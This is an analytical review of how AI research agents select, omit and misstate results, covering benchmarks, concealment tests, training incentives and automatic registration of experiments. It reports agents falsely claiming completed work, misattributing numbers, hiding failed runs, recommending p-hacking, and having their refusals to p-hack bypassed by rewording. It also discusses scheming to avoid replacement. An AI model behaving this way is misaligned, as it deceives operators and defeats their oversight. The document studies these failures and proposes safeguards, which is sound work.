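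In the simulations, the correction cut the rate of false findings to near 5%. It also revealed selection that agents did not report. In an analysis of data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when it looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. Agents sometimes selected strongly while claiming they had not, so an operator can't rely on an agent's description of its search.

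The procedure requires many runs. In tests on data from published experiments, Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent 240 times for each original analysis. They also assume that the agent describes its analysis accurately and selects in a similar way on the smaller samples. If the prompt is so open that the agent almost never chooses the same analysis twice, there are too few repeats to count. The method also can't correct for an operator who reads the first answer and asks the agent to try again.

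Operators sometimes ask agents to help them get a significant result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent used for A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different groups of users. One person asked whether the result was "stat-sig" in any seven-day period, and another wanted a valid reason to remove a date that was preventing significance. Such requests occasionally succeeded. In some sessions, the agent itself recommended p-hacking, for example by removing readings from unfavourable days. The paper doesn't give a rate, but the requests came from real users with an interest in a positive result.

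Some agents refuse an open request to p-hack, but according to the same paper, Asher and colleagues found in 2026 that rewording the request can get past those refusals. A request for a justified exclusion sounds like good practice, and sometimes it is, since a day with a broken sensor should be left out. It depends on whether the analyst looked for the reason before or after seeing how the exclusion would change the result.

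An operator acting in good faith can also encourage selective reporting. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gives the example of a senior researcher who tells an agent to make sure a reproduction agrees with the published findings. If the code produces a different number, the agent should report the difference, but the instruction gives it a reason to look for another defensible analysis that removes the difference. The operator may never learn that the first attempt failed.

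### A published record with few null results

Selection can begin before anyone runs an experiment. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took research questions from 121,640 recent preprints and asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses about them. They then counted null hypotheses, meaning explicit predictions of no effect, relationship or difference. Human authors seldom proposed these, and all 26 models, including the two that could search the web, proposed them even less often.

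An agent's list of ideas may never include a study meant to show that a popular treatment does nothing. This differs from withholding because there is no result to report. An agent that tests only positive hypotheses can still get null results, and may report them.

Bao and colleagues think the simplest explanation is the file drawer effect, the tendency for null findings to go unpublished. Published papers therefore contain few null findings, and models trained on them learn to propose few. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it by training a model on a more complete record.

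An analysis of nearly 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 found that the share whose abstracts contained no null claim had been falling, perhaps because of registration and other reforms. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, that share rose in both fields, and it rose more in medicine, where AI use is greater. The timing suggests that language models contributed, but other changes in those years could also explain the rise. Authors may also have used chatbots to write more positive abstracts for papers that still report null results in the main text.

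Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a measure of how misleading the published record is, called the null result gap:

Δ = Pr(the literature presents a hypothesis as successful | it is published) − Pr(the hypothesis is true or replicates | it is published).

If about 92% of published hypotheses in psychology are reported as successes and about 36% hold up when other researchers repeat the study, the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 36% figure comes from a project that repeated 100 psychology studies. Chauhan gives rougher estimates of the gap for drug discovery (0.60) and cancer biology (0.35).

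The gap is a useful warning to anyone building an agent that treats published papers as established facts. It is a poor measure of the file drawer alone, because small samples and p-hacking also produce findings that don't replicate. A failed replication also doesn't prove the original hypothesis false, since the second study may have missed a real effect. Chauhan describes the estimates as order-of-magnitude figures and chose fields with unusually well-documented problems.

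The next step in Chauhan's argument is weaker because it relies on assumed multipliers. An agent's literature search may favour positive papers, its summary may leave out qualifications, and an automated reviewer may rate confident claims more highly. Chauhan gives these three stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, and concludes from their product, about 2.18, that a standard pipeline can more than double the distortion. Nobody measured these multipliers in a working research agent, and Chauhan presents them as cautious settings inspired by related studies. The 1.4 draws partly on the 40-point difference that Franco and colleagues found, but that is a difference in publication rates among survey experiments and does not directly measure what a search tool retrieves.

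Chauhan also shows that lower multipliers still produce amplification, with a product of 1.33 if all three are 1.1. This follows from the definition, which requires every multiplier to be at least 1. The index therefore can't represent an agent that reduces the distortion, as one might by searching trial registers for unpublished results. The paper also uses the same name for the product of the multipliers and for that product times the gap. For psychology, the second quantity is about 1.22. A gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so this figure has no clear meaning beyond "large".

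The three mechanisms could still be real. An experimenter could measure them by giving an agent a collection of papers with a known proportion of null results and comparing that with the proportion in what the agent retrieves, summarises and recommends for further study.

### When writing up costs almost nothing

Of the reasons researchers leave null results unreported, the labour of writing them up is the one that largely disappears with agents. Nine of the 26 researchers in the survey-experiment study had put other projects first, but an operator with an agent doesn't have to make that choice. If a report costs a few cents, even a small chance that someone will use the null result can justify it.

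Reporting every result shifts some of the work to readers. Chen and colleagues' agents tried 1,601 methods, and a full paper on each would make the important findings about as hard to find as if they were left unpublished. A short entry for each run, giving its settings, outcome measure and score, would be more useful, and an agent can produce one automatically.

Removing the work of writing would not stop results from being selected by outcome. The fifteen researchers who expected journals to reject their null results were responding to a reward, and easier writing would not have changed what journals accepted. Agents face comparable rewards when a judge sees test scores, when only the best submission counts, or when they are prompted for a compelling finding. The motive comes from the people who set those terms, but a result can be omitted without anyone deciding to hide it.

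This selection could get worse when experiments are easy to repeat. A social scientist who can run only one survey has one result to report or withhold, while an agent may have a hundred runs to choose from. The simplest protection is for the operator to ask for the number of runs and their average score alongside the best score. This helps only if the agent's count is accurate, and Sol's write-up in InnovationEval did not mention its reruns.

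## Misstated and concealed results in agents' reports

An operator who asks an agent how many runs it made can confirm the answer only by checking the agent's records. Kim, Lee and colleagues checked all 135 papers in their benchmark, Into the Unknown, this way, and 114 failed. Some gave the wrong number of training passes, and others described experiments that never took place. The failure count alone doesn't show how often an agent left out something it knew.

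### How the papers failed

Ten scientists, mostly current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. About half of the tasks were exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published the answers, so Kim and colleagues could not check the agents' papers against a correct result. Instead, they worked with the scientists to write conditions that a good paper must meet, and gave these to the agents in advance. One condition was that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry.

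Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, had no time limit, and could return to unfinished work up to five times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then judged each submission four times, answering an average of about 18 questions on its integrity. A submission passed only if it passed on every question.

In 90 papers, the description of the work did not match the code. In 85, the reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 papers claimed work that the agent had not completed. Many papers had more than one of these faults. Cruder cheating was much less common. Only two papers presented results as computed when the agent had typed them into the code, though in 23 the agent used data during development that it should have kept for the final test.

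| Agent | Papers passing every item, out of 15 | Papers passing at least 90% of items | Average share of items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 | 0 each | 0 each | 54% to 67% |

Agents differ so much that an overall failure rate is a poor guide to any one of them. GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed to have completed work in one of its 15 papers, while each of the six agents that never passed did so in nine to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90% of the items and its predecessor, Opus 5, only 60%, so the problem can shrink quickly from one model to the next.

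Many of the false claims probably began with poor checking. Kim and colleagues examined the logs of 64 submissions from seven of the agents. In 58 of them, the agent treated a limited check as proof of something broader, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. The other six were all by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 58, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. The agent wrote a completion check from the launch program's list of runs, so the check reported that 41 of 41 runs had finished, although four planned experiments had never started.

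### Real numbers from the wrong source

Some commentators described the failures as fabrication. To test this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, 158 came from the result that the paper described, and 53 were unsupported. The agents' files contained 47 of the unsupported numbers, but as results of a different experiment, measure or run. The sample included extra numbers that an automatic checker had already matched to a source. After adjusting for this, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are real values from the wrong place.

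One paper reported that a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the 1.57 in the agent's files was a time in seconds. Another reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that was the baseline's fidelity. In another case, an agent reported the result from a single random seed as the average of several.

The other six numbers had no source in the files, but this doesn't prove that the agents invented them. Some came from earlier literature, and agents may have calculated others while writing without saving the calculation. The labelling seems fairly reliable, since two annotators, both members of the research team, agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled.

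The 81% applies only to numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It leaves out misstated counts that the benchmark's judge found, such as a claim of ten random seeds when the agent ran nine, or 400 training passes when the logs recorded 320. It also doesn't cover the 68 papers that claimed work the agent hadn't finished.

Misattributed results could also reflect a bias towards good news. Giving the baseline's high score to the new method makes the method look better, while other mix-ups would make it look worse. The four labels that Alfaqeeh and colleagues used do not record the direction of each error. If the errors were purely accidental, they should make the agent's method look better about as often as they make it look worse. Someone could check this by relabelling the same numbers.

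The judge recorded selective reporting on only 5% of the items that tested for it, but this is probably an underestimate. According to Kim and colleagues, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records, possibly including the required record of attempted work. A judge can't tell that an agent left out a failed run if the files contain no trace of it.

### What the 84% failure rate means

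The 114 failures are 84% of the papers, but the judge failed only 469 of the 2,376 individual items (20%). The two figures differ because one failed item is enough to fail a paper. If an agent had a 90% chance of passing each of 18 independent items, it would pass all of them only 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸). If a paper had to pass only 90% of its items, 104 papers (77%) would still fail.

The failure rate also depends on which model does the grading. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions on the same questions. GPT-6 Astra had passed six of them. Opus passed 12, including seven that Astra had failed, and failed one that Astra had passed. If Opus reversed verdicts at the same rates across the whole benchmark, about 51 submissions would pass and 84 would fail, a failure rate of 62%. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and left out the submissions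 with the largest files.

The better evidence that Opus was more lenient than Astra is that the share of items it failed per paper was 5.4 percentage points lower on average, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Opus also passed twice as many papers, but that doesn't by itself prove leniency. Astra had failed four times as many of the 30 papers as it passed, so even random disagreement would turn more failures into passes than the reverse. Some of the disagreement may well be random. When Kim and colleagues had each model judge 52 submissions four times, Opus gave the same integrity verdict every time for 69% of them and Astra for 87%, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus grade most of their sample only once.

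Each judge also had a possible conflict of interest. Astra graded its own papers in the benchmark, and Opus was most lenient towards agents from its developer, Anthropic, although that pattern could be chance. Both judges still found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' papers and the most in the open-weight agents' papers, so the ranking of these groups is better supported than any failure rate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not establish which judge's grades were closer to a human expert's.

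Each of the 114 failing submissions differs from its records in at least one respect, which is reason enough to check it before relying on it. The difference could be a copying mistake or a known failure that the agent left out. Kim and colleagues describe the submissions as "not honest", which is too strong if it implies that the agents meant to mislead.

### When an omission is concealment

Lists of agents' failures often combine the two. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of 100 research tasks, has a single category for omitting serious limitations "deliberately or carelessly". Anyone with the logs can separate many of these cases by asking whether three conditions hold:

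- **Knowledge:** the log shows that the agent knew the fact before it finished the report.
- **Relevance:** the fact would have changed what the reader concluded or did.
- **Omission:** the fact appears nowhere in what the reader received.

An omission that meets all three conditions is concealment, but if the agent didn't know the fact, the omission is an error. The best evidence that the agent knew is that it stated the fact or changed its plan in response. An error message from thousands of steps earlier is weaker evidence, because the agent may have lost track of it. Relevance is easiest to establish when the operator asked for the missing item. A fact still counts as omitted if the agent only noted it in a file that the operator never receives.

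The test describes what the agent did with information and doesn't establish a motive. The table applies the test to logs published by Kim and colleagues and to cases from three studies of agents doing everyday computer tasks: *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), *AgentDecept* (2026) and *DecepEval* (2026).

| Case | What the log shows | What the agent reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
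| Finding a medical dose (*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*) | The agent's search ended with "Dose found: None" | A confident answer | Concealment |
| Editing a music library (*AgentDecept*) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 added items but gave up on removing others | The additions, with the task marked complete | Concealment |
| Revoking security credentials (*DecepEval*) | The agent recognised that it had no access and did not know whether the credentials still worked | The revocation process was complete | Concealment, encouraged by the instructions |
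| Testing function families (Kim and colleagues) | Claude Fable 5's faulty check found no missing runs | All scheduled runs were complete | Error |
| Simulating quantum dynamics (Kim and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 replaced its most expensive runs with an argument that they would match others | The substitution, in its record of attempts and a closing message | Disclosure |
| Simulating laser beams in plasma (Kim and colleagues) | The test that Claude Opus 4.8 had declared in advance failed at two of four points | The failure, along with a different test that the agent considered fairer | Disclosure |

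Two research cases from earlier sections also meet the conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged in its InnovationEval transcript that reruns would inflate its score, then left the reruns out of its write-up. In one of Luo and colleagues' runs, the agent gave a reason in its log for replacing the dataset but did not mention the replacement in its paper.

Some agents reported false information rather than only omitting facts. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* describes agents that could not open a requested document and presented numbers from another file as if they came from the requested one. Others made up a report and then analysed it as though it were a source. In a case from *AgentDecept*, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In a research report, these would be misattribution and fabrication, and the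 logs would show both.

Whoever wrote the instructions in the credentials case is partly responsible, because they urged the agent to continue and report success. An operator would rarely be that explicit, but might tell an agent to finish whatever happens. *DecepEval* found that agents under pressure to report progress often understood the true state of the work and still overstated it or withheld its limits, so a more capable agent would not necessarily report more accurately.

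The two disclosed cases show why a benchmark of research quality can be a misleading guide to candour. Kim and colleagues count it as a weakness when an agent notices an unmet requirement and documents it instead of fixing it, which they call insufficient backtracking. They found this in 34 of the 64 submissions whose logs they examined. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol's method missed its efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on all three additional materials. The agent stopped trying to improve the method and wrote the paper around those results. A scientist might wish it had tried harder, but the operator did learn that the method had failed.

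These cases show that concealment happens, but not how often, because researchers chose them as illustrations. In a small study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues had agents work on the research questions of two unpublished papers, then reviewed the agents' code and exchanges with the underlying model. They found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. Four of the 11 people they surveyed had expected an agent to misreport or lie about whether an experiment succeeded. Two papers are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an agent can write up an entire project without concealing results.

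In *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues report that one agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but verification confirmed none of them. Without logs, readers can't tell whether the agent knew it had failed or never checked.

### Claims that contradict the agent's own data

A report's conclusion can also contradict its own results. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave agents a simulation of a light detector buried in glacial ice and asked them whether the arrival times of light could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. One measure that works is the share of an event's light that arrives within about a nanosecond of the first photon, which is higher for muons. The overall spread of arrival times is almost the same for both particles when they pass 10 metres from the detector, although it looks like a good alternative.

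In one run, Claude Opus 4.6's instructions falsely stated that electrons would have the higher early share, and the agent correctly rejected the claim after calculating the shares. It then preferred the overall spread as a measure, arguing that geometry gives muon light a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. It missed that its own table contradicted this, with a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres and 6.52 for electrons. It also dismissed the early share as unreliable, although its table showed that muons had the higher early share at all three distances.

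Eulig found correct-looking results with a faulty explanation in four of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in three of eight runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. The reports all came from one simulation, Eulig alone classified them, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The counts show that the problem exists but are a poor estimate of how common it is.

Most of these misstatements are probably errors rather than concealment. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported that its measure gave the opposite result at 25 metres, attributed this to light scattering, and still called the measure "a robust indicator". Readers of that report can see the contrary result and reject the conclusion, so it doesn't meet the omission condition. Eulig classified only the final report of the Claude run, and we can't tell from that report whether the agent noticed the contradiction.

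Checking where each number came from would not catch these mistakes, because the numbers are correct and the explanation is wrong. Better instructions helped only some models. When Eulig required the agents to follow five steps, including listing what could be wrong with their conclusions, the fault appeared in none of Claude's five runs, compared with three of five under open-ended instructions. But it appeared in both of the Gemini runs that used the same steps.

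### How training can teach omission

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person or another model. If it sees only the final report, training can produce omissions in four steps:

1. The model attempts a difficult task several times, and most of the attempts fail at least partly.
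2. Its reports differ by chance. Some mention the failure and others do not.
3. The grader can't see the logs, so it gives higher scores to reports that appear to describe success.
4. The algorithm strengthens whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts, including leaving out the failure.

Suppose the model makes ten attempts. Two succeed and score 1 each. Four fail, and their reports disclose the failure and score 0.3 each for partial work. The other four fail, but their reports omit the failure. The grader notices one omission and scores that report 0, but gives the other three a score of 1. The average score is 0.62. Reports that disclose failure score 0.32 below the average, while those that omit it score 0.75 on average, or 0.13 above. An algorithm that compares each attempt with the average will therefore discourage disclosure and encourage omission.

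More generally, let d be the score for an admitted failure and q the proportion of omissions that the grader catches and scores 0. Omission earns more on average when

1 − q > d.

With d at 0.3, the grader would have to catch more than 70% of omissions for admission to score higher on average than omission. The model can learn to omit without intending to deceive anyone or understanding what the reader will believe. The omission only has to occur by chance a few times and score well.

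This explanation predicts more omissions on tasks that are hard to check, because q is lower there. Ryan Greenblatt describes that pattern in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026). In Greenblatt's experience, current models oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This is an experienced user's judgement, not a measured rate.

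Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the safety report published with the model, devotes ten pages to misaligned behaviour by another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview was mocked by Greenblatt and Kokotajlo* compares those pages with Greenblatt's essay and finds them similar in spirit. This suggests that Anthropic has seen comparable problems, but a reader's comparison doesn't establish how often a model hid a failure.

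El and Zou's experiment is better evidence that training models to win approval can change their behaviour, though none of the models they studied reported on experiments.

A model could learn to make the same omissions by imitation, without any grader. Published papers seldom describe every failed attempt, so a model that has learned to write like a scientist may leave failures out too. To separate this from the effect of rewards, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, grading one on its reports alone and the other on its reports and logs. If the first copy left out more failures, the difference would come from the grading. Confession training, which rewards a model separately for admitting its faults, also relies on the idea that rewards can change what a model discloses.

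### Withholding for a model's own aims

A model could also withhold a result because disclosing it would interfere with a goal of its own, such as avoiding replacement by another model. AI safety researchers call this kind of strategic behaviour scheming. Scheming would be harder to correct than a learned habit, because the model would still have a reason to withhold results after its developer changed the rewards.

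The two explanations predict different behavior when a model succeeds. A model that has learned to omit failures should still advertise its successes, whatever they are about, whereas one with its own aims might hide a success even if that lowered its score.

Of the cases above, the music library case looks most like self-interest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped removing items after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It may have been protecting itself, but it could equally have treated the notice as an instruction and then left the unfinished work out of its report, as other agents did. A contributor to the LessWrong version of Greenblatt's essay argues that current models do not scheme, but this is also an opinion.

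The evidence for learned omission is therefore moderate. Several studies have documented the behaviour, the mechanism is simple and a related experiment supports it, but none of these studies shows that grading on reports alone caused a research agent to hide a failure. The evidence that agents withhold findings for aims of their own is very weak, since the cases here can be explained without such aims. The logs show no such aims either, but this is only limited reassurance because they may not record everything that influences a model's behaviour.

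A more direct test would give an agent a finding that should score well but gives people a reason to stop using it, such as clear evidence that a rival model does the same work better. An agent that had only learned to omit failures should report this finding, because the experiment succeeded, while an agent trying to stay in use would have a reason to omit it even if that lowered its score.

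## Registering experiments before they run

An experimenter can safely leave out a bad result only if readers don't know that it exists. Registration puts each experiment on a dated list before anyone knows its result, so readers can tell when a result is missing. Economists have worked out how much difference this should make, and medicine has more than 25 years of experience with it. When the experimenter is an AI agent, the computers that run its experiments can also register them, so registration need not depend on the agent's cooperation.

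### Why silence works

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who have evidence about a product's quality and can either show it to buyers or withhold it. If buyers know the evidence exists, they should assume the worst about the product when a seller withholds it, so sellers do better to disclose it.

The same reasoning applies to experiments. Suppose a result's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The experimenter wants the reader to rate the result as highly as possible, and can hide it but can't lie about it. If the reader assumed a hidden result was average, 0.5, everyone with a result above 0.5 would show it. The hidden results would then lie between 0 and 0.5 and average 0.25, so anyone with a result above 0.25 would gain by showing it too. This continues until only the worst possible result stays hidden.

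Experimenters do hide results, and *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers an explanation in a study of company managers who withhold information such as earnings forecasts. Shareholders may not know whether a manager has a forecast, so when the manager discloses nothing, they can't tell whether the forecast is bad or doesn't exist.

Let p be the probability that evidence exists, and suppose experimenters hide every result below some level t. A reader who meets silence should then estimate the quality at

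[(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × t].

The first term on top covers cases where there is no evidence and the quality is average. The second covers hidden results, which average t/2. The bottom line is the total probability of silence. An experimenter whose result is exactly t gains nothing by either choice, so the estimate must equal t. Solving for t gives

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

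If evidence exists half the time, the worst 41% of results stay hidden. The figure falls to 24% when evidence exists 90% of the time. A register works by raising this probability, but it has to be nearly complete to work well, because the worst 9% of results stay hidden even when evidence exists 99% of the time. Dye reached a similar conclusion about companies in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*. The more likely investors are to learn whether a company has received information, the less it withholds.

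Registering an experiment raises p, but not to 1, because the experiment may have crashed or never started. If nine in ten registered experiments produce a result, an experimenter can still hide the worst 24% of results and let readers suppose that those experiments failed for technical reasons. A good register therefore records what each experiment was meant to test and whether it started and finished.

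The theory also assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which one player could disclose private information to another. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the other players to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many uninformed players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback.

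A small change to the model accounts for such trust. Suppose everyone knows that evidence exists, but a fraction n of readers still assume a hidden result is of average quality. An experimenter who cares about readers' average opinion will hide every result below n/(1 + n). If a quarter of readers are this trusting, the worst 20% of results stay hidden even with a perfect register.

A VoxEU column on these experiments concludes that policymakers should help customers to "understand the sound of silence". A register could help its readers do this by printing the number of unreported runs next to the reported result, so that they don't have to look for it. An operator who regularly compared an agent's reports with the register would also get the repeated feedback that most players in the game lacked.

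### Heart trials and psychology papers

The American government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of medical studies, in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared the results of 55 large trials from before and after that date. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded all of the trials, which tested drugs or dietary supplements for heart and blood-vessel disease.

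| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Main outcome identified in the paper | 23 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The best evidence that registration contributed comes from the other outcomes in the registered trials. In 12 of the 25, the treatment had a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If those investigators had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

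Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% afterwards), so the pattern can't be explained by a shift towards comparing new drugs with effective treatments. Unpublished null results can't explain it either, because leaving them out would make published trials look more successful. Better routine care, which leaves a new treatment less to add, is harder to rule out. The institute was also directly involved in designing and running nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

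None of the earlier trials was registered in advance and all the later ones were, so the comparison can't separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't establish a cause. Also, 18 of the 25 registered trials received their first funding before 2000, when the register did not yet exist, so their investigators must have registered after the work had begun. Registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end, but so could a protocol written years earlier.

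In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan of a study and decides whether to publish the study before anyone has seen the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers from the same period, looking at the first hypothesis in each. The data supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

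Some of that gap may come from how researchers choose the format, since someone who doubts a famous finding has good reason to arrange publication before testing it. Scheel and colleagues consider several explanations and think it plausible that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both.

Registered reports also remove the author's reason to drop a null result, because the journal has already accepted the paper. Registration alone seems to have a smaller effect. Schäfer and Schwarz found in 2019 that 64% of preregistered psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 79% of other papers, and their preregistered group included some registered reports. An operator can copy registered reports by deciding, before an agent starts, to accept its report whatever the result.

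### Missed deadlines and changed results

A 2007 American law also requires sponsors to post the results of many registered trials on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, the FDA could not enforce this requirement until a 2016 rule allowed it to impose fines. The first trials covered by the rule were due to report in January 2018.

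DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 63.8% of them, and for 40.9% on time (HealthDay News, 2020), which left more than 1,500 trials with no results on the register. The journalist Julie Steenhuysen noted that compliance had not improved since July 2018, although sponsors faced possible fines of $10,000 a day. DeVito and colleagues attribute the poor compliance to a lack of enforcement.

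That explanation fits the model in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013), in which firms weigh the penalty for breaking a disclosure law against the benefit of silence. A sponsor that is a year late could owe $3.65 million. But if it puts the chance of a fine at one in a thousand, the expected cost is $3,650, which may be less than the cost of preparing the results.

The law may have raised reporting even without much enforcement. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers trials that were almost all outside the American law, and no British or European law required the universities to report them on that registry. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* follows 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, only some of which were subject to the law.

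| Trials | Legal duty to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov | Results posted there |
|---|---|---|
| American law, due 2018–2019 | All | 64% |
| Seven California universities | Some | 46% |
| Thirty UK universities, October 2020 | Almost none | About 10% |

The rates rise with the legal duty, but the groups differ in other ways. Many of the British trials may have been reported elsewhere. Within five years, the Californian universities had published at least some information on 81% of their trials, in journals, abstracts or the register. Only 64% of the Californian trials were registered in advance, so readers could not compare the results of the rest with an original plan.

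More direct supervision may work better. The FDA can require a company to run particular studies after it approves a drug. In *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) described a July 2026 analysis that found companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them, and had published most of the results. In *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, Hilzenrath (2026) found from official records that many such studies were behind schedule or overdue. Both findings can be true if companies finish late. Companies with a drug on the market also have more to lose by antagonizing the regulator than a university with an old trial does.

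Enforcement of the general reporting law remains light. In October 2026, the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The agency doesn't publicly track who complies, so the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford does, on a website called *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* that lists overdue trials by sponsor.

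A result posted on time may still differ from the one in the journal article. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared the register with articles on late-stage trials in leading medical journals and found at least one discrepancy in the results in 74% of cases. That figure counts any difference, so it overstates how often authors switched a disappointing outcome for a better one. Turner and colleagues could identify clearer cases of switching among the antidepressant trials because the FDA had a record of the original plans. Registration makes switching detectable only if someone compares the plan with the paper.

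### Registration by the computing platform

A clinical register depends on people to fill it in. An agent has to send its code to a computing platform, the machines and software that execute it, and the platform can make the entry itself. In such a system:

1. The agent submits its code and settings, together with the question and the outcome measure.
2. The platform records these with the time and a hash, a short string computed from a file that changes completely if anyone alters the file.
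3. The platform starts the job only after it has made the entry.
4. When the job ends, the platform records whether it finished, crashed or was stopped, and adds the result.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), a study of agents that inherit outdated information, used a lock of this kind. The program that ran the experiments would not start until the researchers had saved a registration record containing the hash of their plan, and it would not start any later experiment until they had saved the analysis of the previous one. The replication began 40 seconds after they saved the main analysis. Most trial sponsors in DeVito and colleagues' study missed their reporting deadline, but these researchers could not continue without saving their analysis.

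The same study also shows how to describe registration honestly. The researchers deposited the full plan and data in a public archive only after these runs, so they call the deposit an archival record rather than a preregistration. For a further experiment, they deposited the plan, prompts and analysis code first. The program would not start until they had downloaded the archived copy and checked that it matched their own files exactly. An outside archive gives readers better evidence of the date than a team's own files, because the team controls the clock and history of those files.

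Other projects have built parts of such a system. In *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026), one agent's proposal and its reasons go into a ledger before another agent runs the experiment. The scores, the decision to keep or reject the change, and the type of any failure are added later. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes two experiments with a fixed plan and fixed thresholds for success. The program logged every request before and after sending it. It would resume an interrupted run only if the log matched the beginning of the plan, so nobody could drop an unlucky start and begin again. In both experiments the software worked but the measurements missed the threshold, and the paper reports this failure in its title.

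The register should include failed jobs too. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) keeps a record of every attempt because research agents' test results can seem to improve when software errors remove difficult runs. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends much the same for robotic laboratories. Its minimum record sets the outcome measure and the standard for success before data collection, then lists every attempt, including retries and inconclusive results. It also separates the conditions the agent ordered from those the apparatus achieved. Software can record its own settings accurately, but a laboratory needs sensors to measure what temperature a sample reached.

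These projects show that automatic registration is practical. They are weaker evidence that it makes agents' reports more complete. Testing that would require giving the same agents the same tasks with and without a register.

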